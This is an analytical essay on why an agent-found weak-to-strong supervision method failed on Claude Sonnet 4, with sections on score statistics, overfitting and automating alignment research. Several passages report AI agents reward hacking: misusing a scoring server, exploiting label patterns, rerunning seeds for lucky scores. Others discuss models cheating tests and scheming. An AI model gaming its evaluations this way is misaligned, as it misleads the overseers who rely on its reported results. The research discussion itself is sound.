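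The real interval could be wider if the comparisons come in groups, for example when several pairs of answers share one request. Grouped comparisons carry less information than the same number of independent ones. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

The other source of uncertainty is the training itself. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples, give slightly different models. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has an interval of about ±1.4 points from this source alone. Adding test questions would not reduce this interval, but repeating the training would, and about eight runs of each method would bring it down to ±0.5.

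Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends that researchers report the number of questions and the standard error with every score, and that when they compare models they also report the difference between their scores and its standard error. Those figures would let a reader tell whether the Sonnet 4 trial was too small.

### From points to PGR

Nobody can compare the half point with the PGR of 0.78 that EM Posterior reached on Qwen without knowing the teacher's score and the ceiling, which Wen and colleagues do not give for Sonnet 4. If the half point is a gain over the teacher, it is a PGR of 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 when the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling is 20 points, and 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 when the gap is 2. A PGR of 0.025 would be a plain failure, but 0.25 would be slightly above the 0.23 that the human researchers reached on Qwen.

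The table shows what different gaps would imply. It uses the ±2.8 points from the example with separate questions and assumes the gap is known exactly.

| Gap between teacher and ceiling | PGR for a gain of 0.5 points | Uncertainty in PGR | Gain needed for a PGR of 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.025 | ±0.14 | 15.6 points |
| 10 points | 0.05 | ±0.28 | 7.8 points |
| 5 points | 0.10 | ±0.57 | 3.9 points |
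| 2 points | 0.25 | ±1.4 | 1.6 points |

Under these assumptions, the true gain could be as large as 3.3 points. If the gap was 10 or 20 points, a gain of that size would fall far short of the laboratory result, and the trial would be good evidence that the method was much less effective than it had been in the laboratory. But even a full repeat of the laboratory success would be hard to detect if the gap was only 2 points. The argument that the trial was too small therefore depends on the gap having been narrow.

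The calculation changes if the half-point gain is over a student trained on the teacher's uncorrected labels rather than over the teacher. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, that student 64%, the student trained with EM Posterior 64.5%, and the ceiling is 80%. Label correction would then raise the PGR from 0.20 to 0.225, and the 0.025 it added would be a ninth of the total.

### Objections to this view

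The half-point figure may be too high. Wen and colleagues reported their best configuration, and the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true effect. Chen and colleagues call their own agents' results "biased upwards" for this reason, since each is the highest of roughly 150. Even five attempts can produce a sizable bias. If noise moves each configuration's score by a standard deviation of 0.5 points, independently of the others, the best of five configurations that all do nothing would show an average gain of about 0.6 points. This applies only if Wen and colleagues chose their best configuration by its score on the held-out data, and they do not say whether they did. If they did, the true effect is probably smaller than half a point and could well be zero or negative.

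The forced choice also can't be the whole explanation, because it worked on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model whose single-token preferences were good enough for a PGR of 0.78. Something else must have changed, whether it was how Sonnet 4 responded to the prompts or how hard the production comparisons were. If the comparisons were too hard, a better way of asking might help very little.

What counts as success also depends on how much the method is changed. Under the rule the team followed on math and coding, rewording a prompt would arguably count as tuning, but replacing a single-token choice with written reasoning looks more like adding a new part. If people have to work out a new way to read each model's preferences before EM Posterior helps, then the original method has not transferred, even if a repaired version later does well. The agents had delivered a recipe that worked on Qwen, but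 much of the work of making it useful on Sonnet 4 would remain.

Even if a repaired version worked, EM Posterior might have contributed little. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time, as in the earlier worked example, and better elicitation lets the strong model give a probability of 0.8 to the answer it prefers in every pair. The strong model's preference then overrides the teacher's whenever the two disagree, so the corrected labels match the strong model's own choices, and the teacher affects only the confidence of each label. Training directly on those choices, as in unsupervised elicitation, might work just as well. A rerun would need to include that comparison to show that the agents' method had added anything.

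I find the elicitation explanation plausible, but it has had no direct test.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic appears not to have published a rerun of the Sonnet 4 test with either of the untried scoring methods or any of the agents' other ideas. Anthropic's summary of the August paper by Chen and colleagues mentions the earlier experiment but, like the paper's main text, does not return to Sonnet 4. In the summary, Anthropic promises further work on production-grade models, following a trial in which an agent worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The authors do not seem to have commented again on why the April transfer failed.

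## Second view: the methods fit the models and data they were found on

Another explanation Anthropic offers is that the agents "tend to capitalize on opportunities unique to the models and datasets they're given", so their methods might not work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues say much the same in the technical report. A method found by search works because of some feature of the data or the models, and it will transfer only if the new setting has that feature too.

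Press coverage tended to favour this explanation. Clark gives it as the reason for the failure and leaves out Anthropic's suggestion that the trial was too limited. The Decoder reports both explanations, but stresses that the laboratory experiments all used small open models and describes the agents' exploitation of quirks as "a fundamental issue". Anthropic had been reluctant to call the cause fundamental.

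The two views partly describe the same fact. EM Posterior relies on the untrained strong model's forced-choice preferences, which were good enough on Qwen3-4B-Base and apparently not on Sonnet 4. On the first view, the team asked for Sonnet 4's preferences in the wrong way. On the second, the agents had built a method around something Qwen happened to do well. The difference matters in practice because, if the second view is right, many of the agents' other methods would also fail on Sonnet 4, each because a different feature it relied on was missing.

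### The transfer tests on math and coding

Before the Sonnet 4 trial, the team tested two methods that the agents had found on chat on the math and coding testbeds. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math, almost as high as its 0.97 on chat. On coding it reached 0.47, still about double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on coding.

Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the strong student's zero-shot predictions, the judgments a model makes before any training on the task. Those predictions were much worse on code than on math. Their explanation for Sonnet 4 is very similar. In both cases, the method relied on the model's judgments of the answers before training, and those judgments were not good enough to use. Unlike the student trained on code, the Sonnet 4 student performed about as well as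 before, perhaps because its preferences before training were weak rather than confidently wrong.

The technical report does not name the second method. EM Posterior fits the description because it starts from the untrained model's choice between A and B. However, Anthropic calls the second method the agents' "second-best", and EM Posterior scored 0.78, while another method in the report scored 0.93. That other method fits the description badly, because it reads the model's internal activations and does not use its zero-shot answers. Either the news post used "second-best" loosely or the report never describes the second method. If it was EM Posterior, the team tried a method on Sonnet 4 that had already failed once for much the same reason, so the result should not have been surprising.

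The math and coding tests used the same two Qwen models as the chat search, so they could show whether a method depended on chat data but not whether it depended on Qwen. The Sonnet 4 trial changed the student, the data and the training systems together. No experiment the team reported in April changed only the models, so it is unclear whether EM Posterior failed because of the new model or the new data. Running it on the original chat data with a different pair of open models would help separate the two, and the released code makes that fairly easy.

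### What repeated scoring does to a result

Wen and colleagues give a practical reason for allowing unlimited submissions, which turned their test set into a validation set. Capping submissions made the agents game the score less only when the cap was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any cap loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and found the same tricks.

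Unlimited scoring can inflate a result even if no agent does anything improper, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose an agent tries 100 equally good methods, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top-scoring method will look about 5 points better than it is.

The table extends the example to other numbers of attempts. It assumes that each attempt's luck is independent and follows a bell curve, and it converts points to PGR using a 20-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

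| Equally good methods tried | How much the best one's score overstates it | The same in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points | 0.15 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 points | 0.39 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of attempts, and this kind of luck alone cannot explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. With a 20-point gap, that rise is 14.8 points, more than seven times the standard deviation. An agent would need over ten trillion attempts to have a fair chance of a rise that large by luck. If the gap were only 5 points, though, the best of 100 worthless variations would overstate PGR by 1.0. The team had picked the Qwen models partly for their wide gap, but the math result is better evidence against luck, because a lucky fit to the chat test could not have produced a score of 0.94 on different questions where the agents had not searched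 for the method.

Selection of this kind also can't explain the Sonnet 4 result. Even if it had inflated EM Posterior's PGR of 0.78 on Qwen by 0.25, the method's true PGR there would still have been 0.53, more than double the human score.

The agents sometimes deliberately tried to get higher scores by luck. In one case that Wen and colleagues call extreme, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the cycle. The table does not cover this, because some of the gains from luck can carry over from one generation to the next and accumulate. In Anthropic's August follow-up, Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a higher score, which was the only form of cheating that got a method into the top three.

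*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives some reason to think that agents overfit less than one might fear when they see only scores. Claude agents worked to improve models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each. One task, training a reward model on human preferences, was close to the April chat task. Scores on a further set of examples, which played no part in the search, rose along with the scores the agents were optimizing, and no overfitting appeared on any dataset. The agents did about as well when they were told only whether each new model had beaten the previous best.

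Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit by giving them direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. The April agents' setup was closer to the first one, since the correct labels stayed outside their sandboxes, but some agents misused the scoring server in ways that made the difference less clear.

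In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from a research agent built at Meta. They tested it on 30 past data-science competitions and ranked it against the human entrants. When the agent scored its own work on splits of the data that it could change, its average standing stayed at around the 57th percentile between 24 and 72 hours. With a fixed, hidden test, it rose from the 72nd to the 76th over the same period. Basing the final choice on data kept out of the search, rather than on data used in it, made very little difference. They conclude that much of what earlier work had called overfitting was noise from inconsistent scoring, such as lucky splits and bugs. They add that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

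Anthropic's scoring server likewise used a fixed test with hidden labels. These findings make it more likely that the agents' chat scores would hold up on new examples from the same sources, with the same Qwen models. They are much weaker evidence of how the methods would perform on Sonnet 4, because a method can score just as well on new chat comparisons and still depend entirely on how Qwen responds to a forced choice.

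### Reward hacking

Some of the agents' entries raised the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The agents found patterns in the datasets that predicted the labels without judging the answers. They misused the scoring server to get information it was supposed to withhold. On coding, they worked out labels in a way that bypassed both the teacher and the student. Anthropic says that it detected these entries and excluded them from the reported scores. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

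Any trick that escaped detection would be an extreme case of a method fitted to the models and data it was found on. It would score well in the laboratory and be useless elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test sets should have helped to catch such methods, but Wen and colleagues found that on math and coding, methods exploiting patterns in the training data scored well on those sets too.

A likely reason is that the team put the sets together in the same way, even though the questions differed. The coding sets, for example, come from the same collection of exercises and differ in difficulty. If the process of collecting solutions and labeling them right or wrong leaves a pattern in the data, harder exercises will carry the same pattern. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

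This somewhat weakens the evidence from the chat testbed, where the out-of-distribution score is part of the reported result, though the team chose that testbed for the search because it was harder to game. The problem also matters less for EM Posterior, because its published pseudocode can be inspected and contains no obvious shortcut. Its result of 0.78 may be partly due to lucky seeds, but the method appears to do the task as intended.

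### From small models to large ones

Wen and colleagues also warn that ideas found on small models may fail on large ones. Methods that fail on small models can also work on large ones. In their experiments, methods based on reinforcement learning or on in-context learning (putting worked examples in the prompt) mostly failed because the small models were not capable enough. An agent searching on Qwen would learn to avoid these methods, even though they might work best for a stronger model. A method that relies on a strong model's zero-shot judgment, meanwhile, might fail on a small one.

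That last example doesn't fit well with the Sonnet 4 result. EM Posterior relies on the strong model's zero-shot judgment, yet it did worse on Sonnet 4 than on a model with 4 billion parameters, when by this reasoning it should have done better. The idea that methods found on small models stop working on more capable ones is therefore too simple to explain this failure.

Size could still have shrunk the gain in another way, because small models are more sensitive to tuning than larger ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with between 4 million and 268 million parameters, using hundreds of combinations of settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A search on a small model can therefore produce a large improvement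 just by finding good settings. The same search would improve a larger model less, because good settings are easier to find there.

The agents' improvement on Qwen may have been partly of this kind, since the human researchers had left some easy gains there. A company's production training is presumably well tuned before anyone adds a new idea to it. But the comparison is loose, because Lourie and colleagues studied models far smaller than Qwen3-4B-Base, and general training on text rather than training on a weak teacher's labels. They are also optimistic about small experiments in general, which they think have misled researchers mainly because the researchers tuned too little. With 4 or 16 combinations per model size, they could see no regular trend from small models to larger ones, but with 256 they could predict the larger models' results accurately.

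In a smaller result from a different kind of search, a lead found on one model nearly disappeared on a larger one. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a search for good mixtures of training data on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, followed by a check of several mixtures on a model with 7 billion. The two best mixtures on the small model were also the two best on the large one, in the opposite order. But the mixture that scored best on the small model had beaten another by 5.9 points there, 42.2 to 36.3, and beat it by only 0.1 on the large model. Whether this counts as a successful transfer depends on whether the goal was to preserve the ranking or the size of the gain.

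The effect of a setting can even reverse when the model and data change. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent first tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and 10 classes, and found that it did better without mixup, a technique that trains a model on blends of two images. The agent then moved to a model with 22 million parameters and 100 classes, where mixup helped, but it carried over its old settings and did not check them until a person prompted it to. The study attributes the reversal to the larger number of classes rather than the size of the model, although the model and data had changed at the same time, as in the Sonnet 4 trial.

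Longer training can expose the same problem. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, had agents improve a program for training a small language model, and judged each version after ten minutes of training. They then ran six of the winning programs, unchanged, for an hour. Several stayed ahead of the original program for more than 40 minutes, but all six had fallen behind it by the end of the hour. Two of the programs they examined had lowered their learning rates to the minimum within the first half hour, which suits a short run but leaves the model learning slowly for the rest of a longer one.

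The team also let an agent search again with an hour of training per attempt, using a library of ideas from the ten-minute searches. The agent produced a program that beat the original at the same model size. So the ideas still worked with longer training, but only after a new search had selected and adapted them. No such search was done to adapt EM Posterior to Sonnet 4.

### Evidence that the methods were not just quirks

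The top method's results on math and coding are the main evidence against a strong form of this view. If the method worked only because of an oddity in HelpSteer, the source of the chat training data, it should not have closed 94% of the gap on competition mathematics. The team could retune its settings for each testbed, but that alone is unlikely to make a method built on an irrelevant pattern succeed. The drop to 0.47 on coding suggests that part of the method's advantage depended on the task. This evidence concerns only the top method, not EM Posterior.

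Wen and colleagues also looked for signs of overfitting in the methods themselves. They worried that agents would pile up tricks, perhaps twenty in one method, each adding a little to the score on one dataset. So they tracked lines of code, lines of pseudocode, and a complexity rating from Claude. All three rose along with PGR early in the search. Later, PGR kept rising while complexity stayed nearly level. The agents also ran many tests of whether a single component mattered by removing it, so most useless parts were already gone.

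This is mildly reassuring, because a method with few parts has fewer ways to fit one dataset. Bertran and colleagues also found that a fresh agent could usually match the first agent's results from a 32-token description. But line counts don't detect every kind of fitting. Picking a lucky seed adds no code, and neither does changing a threshold until the score goes up. A short method can also depend on a single property of one model, as EM Posterior does. The levelling-off wasn't a general pattern either. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, the agents' methods grew more complex during the search on all ten problems.

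The evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow version of Anthropic's claim. At least two attempts to transfer an agent's method had problems when the strong model's untrained judgment was poor. Nothing published in April shows that the agents' methods in general worked only on Qwen.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to repeat the April search on the production model. Agents would get the base version of Sonnet 4, a weak teacher, the company's chat comparisons and a server that returned a PGR, and would look for methods from scratch. Wen and colleagues write that ideas from small models might do worse than ideas the agents would find directly on large ones, but they report no such search. Chen and colleagues later let an agent search on a Claude model, but with a different task, so their trial does not replace this test.

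If the agents found a method that closed much of the gap on Sonnet 4, that would show the task is solvable there and that the problem was the method carried over from Qwen. Running the new method on the Qwen models would then test whether it was fitted to Sonnet 4 in the same way. If a long search on Sonnet 4 also found nothing, the failure would be less likely to come from fitting methods to Qwen and more likely to come from the teacher or the production comparisons.

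Cost may be one reason the team did not do this. The April search cost about $18,000 even with small models, because a search needs many training runs. A cheaper control would be to run the human researchers' four methods on Sonnet 4, but neither of Anthropic's accounts includes those scores. If training on the teacher's confident labels, for instance, had produced a clear gain where EM Posterior produced none, the agents' method would look unusually dependent on Qwen. If all four methods had also changed the score by no more than noise, the failure would be little evidence of a problem specific to methods found by agents.

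## Third view: success on a scored task says little about most alignment research

If EM Posterior had worked on Sonnet 4, Anthropic would have gained a better way to train a production model on unreliable labels. But it would still have learned little about how much agents can do in other alignment research, because its agents had a score to optimize, which most alignment researchers lack.

When it announced the results, Anthropic conceded that it had deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are much less neat. It added that the agents' success was not a sign that AI models had become general-purpose alignment scientists.

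### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Alignment researchers call a task crisp if it has a clear test of success and fuzzy if it doesn't. In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which treats crisp and fuzzy as two ends of a spectrum. Experts reliably agree on whether someone has completed a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Reasonable experts may disagree on a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies.

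Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Few people could specify exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but anyone can see whether it does. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the aether, a medium that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. The evidence for it was poor, but physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

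In the April task, the better of two methods was the one with the higher PGR. Whether a company should use a method to train a model it plans to release is less clear-cut. Wen and colleagues note that production adds "fuzzy rewards", such as whether a method uses hardware efficiently and fits the existing infrastructure.

PGR doesn't account for the compute a method needs in training or at test time. The method that scored 0.93 trains sixteen students and, at test time, shows every pair of answers to all of them in both orders. That takes 32 passes through a model, compared with one for an ordinary student. EM Posterior trains its student twice, but the finished student needs only one pass. A company could reasonably prefer EM Posterior despite its lower score, although Wen and colleagues don't say why they chose it for Sonnet 4.

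### The Sonnet 4 trial had a score too

None of this explains the half-point result. The team measured the Sonnet 4 student on held-out data, and the method failed to raise that score after raising a similar one earlier. The failure alone therefore can't show that unscored work is the obstacle. The fuzzy production goals don't explain the result either, since the team got the method running on Anthropic's infrastructure and was disappointed by the score.

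The trial does show that someone had to check the result outside the benchmark. The PGR of 0.78 on Qwen did not indicate that the gain would disappear on Sonnet 4. People decided to run the check, picked the method and data, chose how to read the model's preferences, and decided when to stop trying new configurations.

They then had to explain the failure, which was a fuzzy task, unlike the crisp one of detecting it. A gain of half a point is consistent with both poor elicitation and a method fitted to Qwen. Researchers cannot tell from the score which mattered more, and they can reasonably disagree about it.

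### Judging how far a result carries

Bowkis and colleagues consider a more ambitious plan than the April experiment. AI agents would do the research needed to align the next generation of models, which would do the same for the generation after that. Before each handover, someone would have to estimate the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without sabotaging the research, the agents could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but wrong.

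Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network, because they can't safely give a very powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Someone must then judge how much evidence each result provides about the powerful model. Bowkis and colleagues expect these judgments to contain systematic errors, whether they come from people or from agents trained on human feedback.

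Weak-to-strong supervision is one of these proxies, and even a PGR of 0.97 doesn't show how far the result would apply to people supervising a superhuman system. For the much smaller step from Qwen to Sonnet 4, Anthropic could run a test instead of relying on judgment, because it had the model and a failed training run would hurt no one. Nobody has yet built a superhuman model to test, and once one exists, the test may be dangerous.

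In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note written for colleagues at the same institute, explains why this may not hold for alignment. Feedback is often either direct or safe, but not both. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. Researchers who want more capable or profitable AI can usually get feedback that is fairly direct and fairly safe, because a bad idea eventually shows up in benchmark scores or revenue. Alignment researchers may have no tasks with comparable feedback. Griffin leaves open whether such tasks exist, but thinks the prospects for automated alignment depend heavily on the answer.

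Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch than people's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. They can produce more research than anyone has time to check, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots.

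Shared blind spots matter most when someone combines many results. The paper gives the example of ten studies that all suggest a model is safe but rest on the same assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance the model is scheming, that a safe model passes every study, and that a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and a scheming model would then pass all ten, the same ten passes reduce it only to about 9%.

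This is a forecast, and the paper reports no experiment to test it. Its evidence from existing models comes partly from tasks where cheating is easy to define, such as impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite the April experiment only briefly, as an example of early automation in which people set the metric and agents optimize it, and they do not analyze the Sonnet 4 test.

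### Agents without a score to optimize

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied what agents do when no program can grade their work. The team, led from Princeton University, gave agents the central questions of unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the findings. Each paper's own authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a leading conference. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

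The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first paper's question was whether researchers can break a language model's persona into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second's was how to build a detector that warns, without access to the correct answers, when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of credit for its own model use, separate credit for GPUs, and web access.

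The reviewers rejected both papers, and were confident in doing so.

| Criterion | Persona paper | Tabular-data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to work around a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The reviewers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

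The agents went wrong when they had to decide what their results meant. The agent on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent on the tabular question rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that a model's internals offer no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent.

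Both agents had plenty of feedback. Each could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither tried a fundamentally different approach. In April, an agent with a weak method could see its low PGR and compare it with the PGR of its next idea. A critical review gives much less guidance about what to try instead.

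Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close, which they disclose as a possible bias. Still, the scores are low enough that bias probably doesn't account for the rejections, and the AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections.

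Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the tabular task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The agent used up its credit in just over two days and again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion. This makes it less likely that the first agent software caused the problem. The team plans tests with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Kirgis and colleagues list the April experiment among studies in which a program grades the result, but the score may not explain why its outcome differed from this one. The two experiments also set very different standards. The April agents had to beat two people who had spent a week tuning known methods, while the August agents had to satisfy researchers who had spent months on the question and used far more computing power. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days. A cleaner comparison would be to rerun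 the April search without the scoring server. The agents would have to decide which method to submit, and the team would compute its PGR only at the end.

### Turning judgment into a score

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, thinks researchers can make much of the field measurable. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he points out that PGR already covers several research areas. Researchers can test production models with automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the conversation. They can use automated attacks to test methods from AI control, the study of how to use untrusted models safely. In other areas, they could write a grading rubric, let agents optimize against it, and revise it until it is hard to game.

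Leike calls auditing very imperfect but says it has guided real improvements. Judged by audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. He also argues that alignment researchers spend only a small part of their time on decisions that require research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, so agents that could do only the engineering would still speed up the work greatly.

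The same essay says that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its research focused on supervising advanced models on them for much of 2025. On the day of the April announcement, Leike (2026) wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes taste to evaluate. The post is consistent with the essay, because many areas can have a usable metric even if most of the work lacks one.

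*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, introduces a benchmark for measuring research taste. It uses 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research to test whether a model can pick the ones that experienced researchers prefer. With so few comparisons, a model that agreed with the researchers 70% of the time would have a 95% interval of about ±9 percentage points, assuming the comparisons are independent. The benchmark also treats experts' preferences as the right answer, which is the assumption that Bowkis and colleagues distrust.

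Wen and colleagues conclude from the April experiment that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Researchers would need to find metrics, datasets and models that agents can optimize against without overfitting. The Sonnet 4 result supports this, because even a carefully built testbed did not predict it. In their August follow-up, Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to alignment failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

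Leike therefore agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that evaluation is the hard part, but they differ over how well people will do it. Leike expects researchers to be able to understand the work of an agent about as good as they are and catch its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues expect the important mistakes to be the ones reviewers overlook. The August experiment somewhat supports Leike's view, because AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws the experts did. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether those reviewers could have recognized a good one.

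Clark is more optimistic about the April result. He lists the failed transfer among the caveats to "a very early sign" that AI research could be automated, and thinks the main question is when machines will be able to propose good research directions. In the shadow evaluations, agents given a question came up with sensible hypotheses but were poor at judging the evidence for them, which suggests a different weakness.

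Anthropic had hoped that weak-to-strong supervision would itself provide a way to get from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones, and Leike gave this as the reason for choosing the problem. For example, people can give only unreliable judgments of how well Claude plans a research project. With a good enough method, a model trained on those judgments could plan better than its supervisors can judge.

The Sonnet 4 result matters most for this plan, because the plan requires methods that work across domains and on models capable enough to do research. In the one form that Anthropic tried, EM Posterior did not measurably help Sonnet 4 judge even the helpfulness of chat answers. The team could tell because it had held-out data to score the student on. With research plans, it might have no reliable labels, which would make it much harder to tell a method that did nothing from one that worked.

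## Later evidence: searching on several benchmarks and on a Claude model itself

In August 2026, Anthropic published a second experiment with Claude agents as researchers. The agents looked for ways to stop models from misbehaving, and Chen and colleagues set up the search so that a method had to do well on more than one test to win. The methods the agents found also worked on new tests and on larger open models. In a separate trial, an agent improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Neither experiment repeated the April task, but both provide evidence on whether methods found by search work only on the models and data used to find them.

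### How the August search differed

The agents worked on ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is reading). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

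In April, the agents had tried to raise one score on one testbed. In August, the score combined three to five benchmarks for each failure. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, disguised harmful requests in three different ways: with a string of odd text at the end, with a role-play, and by rewording. On each benchmark, the team calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

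share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training. The formula looks like PGR's, but its ceiling is a perfect score, while the ceiling in April was the score of a student trained on correct labels. A result of 60% in August therefore can't be compared with a PGR of 0.60.

The team combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third. The ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is 20%. If the method leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline, the score is zero, so an agent that finds a trick for one benchmark gains nothing until it also improves the others.

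The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw their questions. They submitted trained models, whereas the April agents had submitted predictions. An evaluator ran each model, so agents could no longer game the score by submitting chosen answers to find out which were right. For each failure, one further benchmark stayed completely hidden from the agents.

Before a method could run, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read its code and rejected it if it trained on benchmark data or on text from a larger model. The agent also had to write a short paper describing the method, and a second check compared the paper with the code. After training, the evaluator tested the model on general knowledge, grade-school math and instruction following, and disqualified it if it had clearly become worse at any of them.

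### Results on the ten failures

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Chen and colleagues then ran a leading method for each failure on a larger model.

| Failure | Model used in the search | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Gemma-2-9B |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Qwen3.5-4B |
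| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Olmo-3-7B |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Phi-4 14B |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Phi-4 14B |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Phi-4 14B |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Phi-4 14B |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Qwen3.5-4B |

On the hidden benchmarks, the top method for each failure beat the untrained baseline. The gains also held on the larger models, which had 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters. For four of the failures, the larger model came from a different developer. A method for power seeking that the agents developed on Meta's Llama, for example, also worked on Microsoft's Phi. These results are the best evidence so far that agents' methods can work on models other than the one they were found on.

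The team used the hidden benchmarks to choose which leading method to try on the larger models, so scores on those benchmarks may be slightly inflated. Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, gave a cleaner test because the team didn't use its results to choose anything. In a Petri audit, one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10. The agents' methods improved on the baseline for almost every failure and conversation length, on both the small and the larger models.

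These transfers were easier than the one to Sonnet 4 in some ways. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and all the models the agents searched on had already been trained as assistants. Chen and colleagues also matched each failure with a small model that had plenty of room to improve, whereas nobody outside Anthropic knows how much Sonnet 4 had. The methods may also transfer better. About three quarters of them trained a model partly on its own outputs, which a new model can generate again. EM Posterior also takes its signal from the model being trained, but it needs that model to have firm and fairly accurate preferences between two answers.

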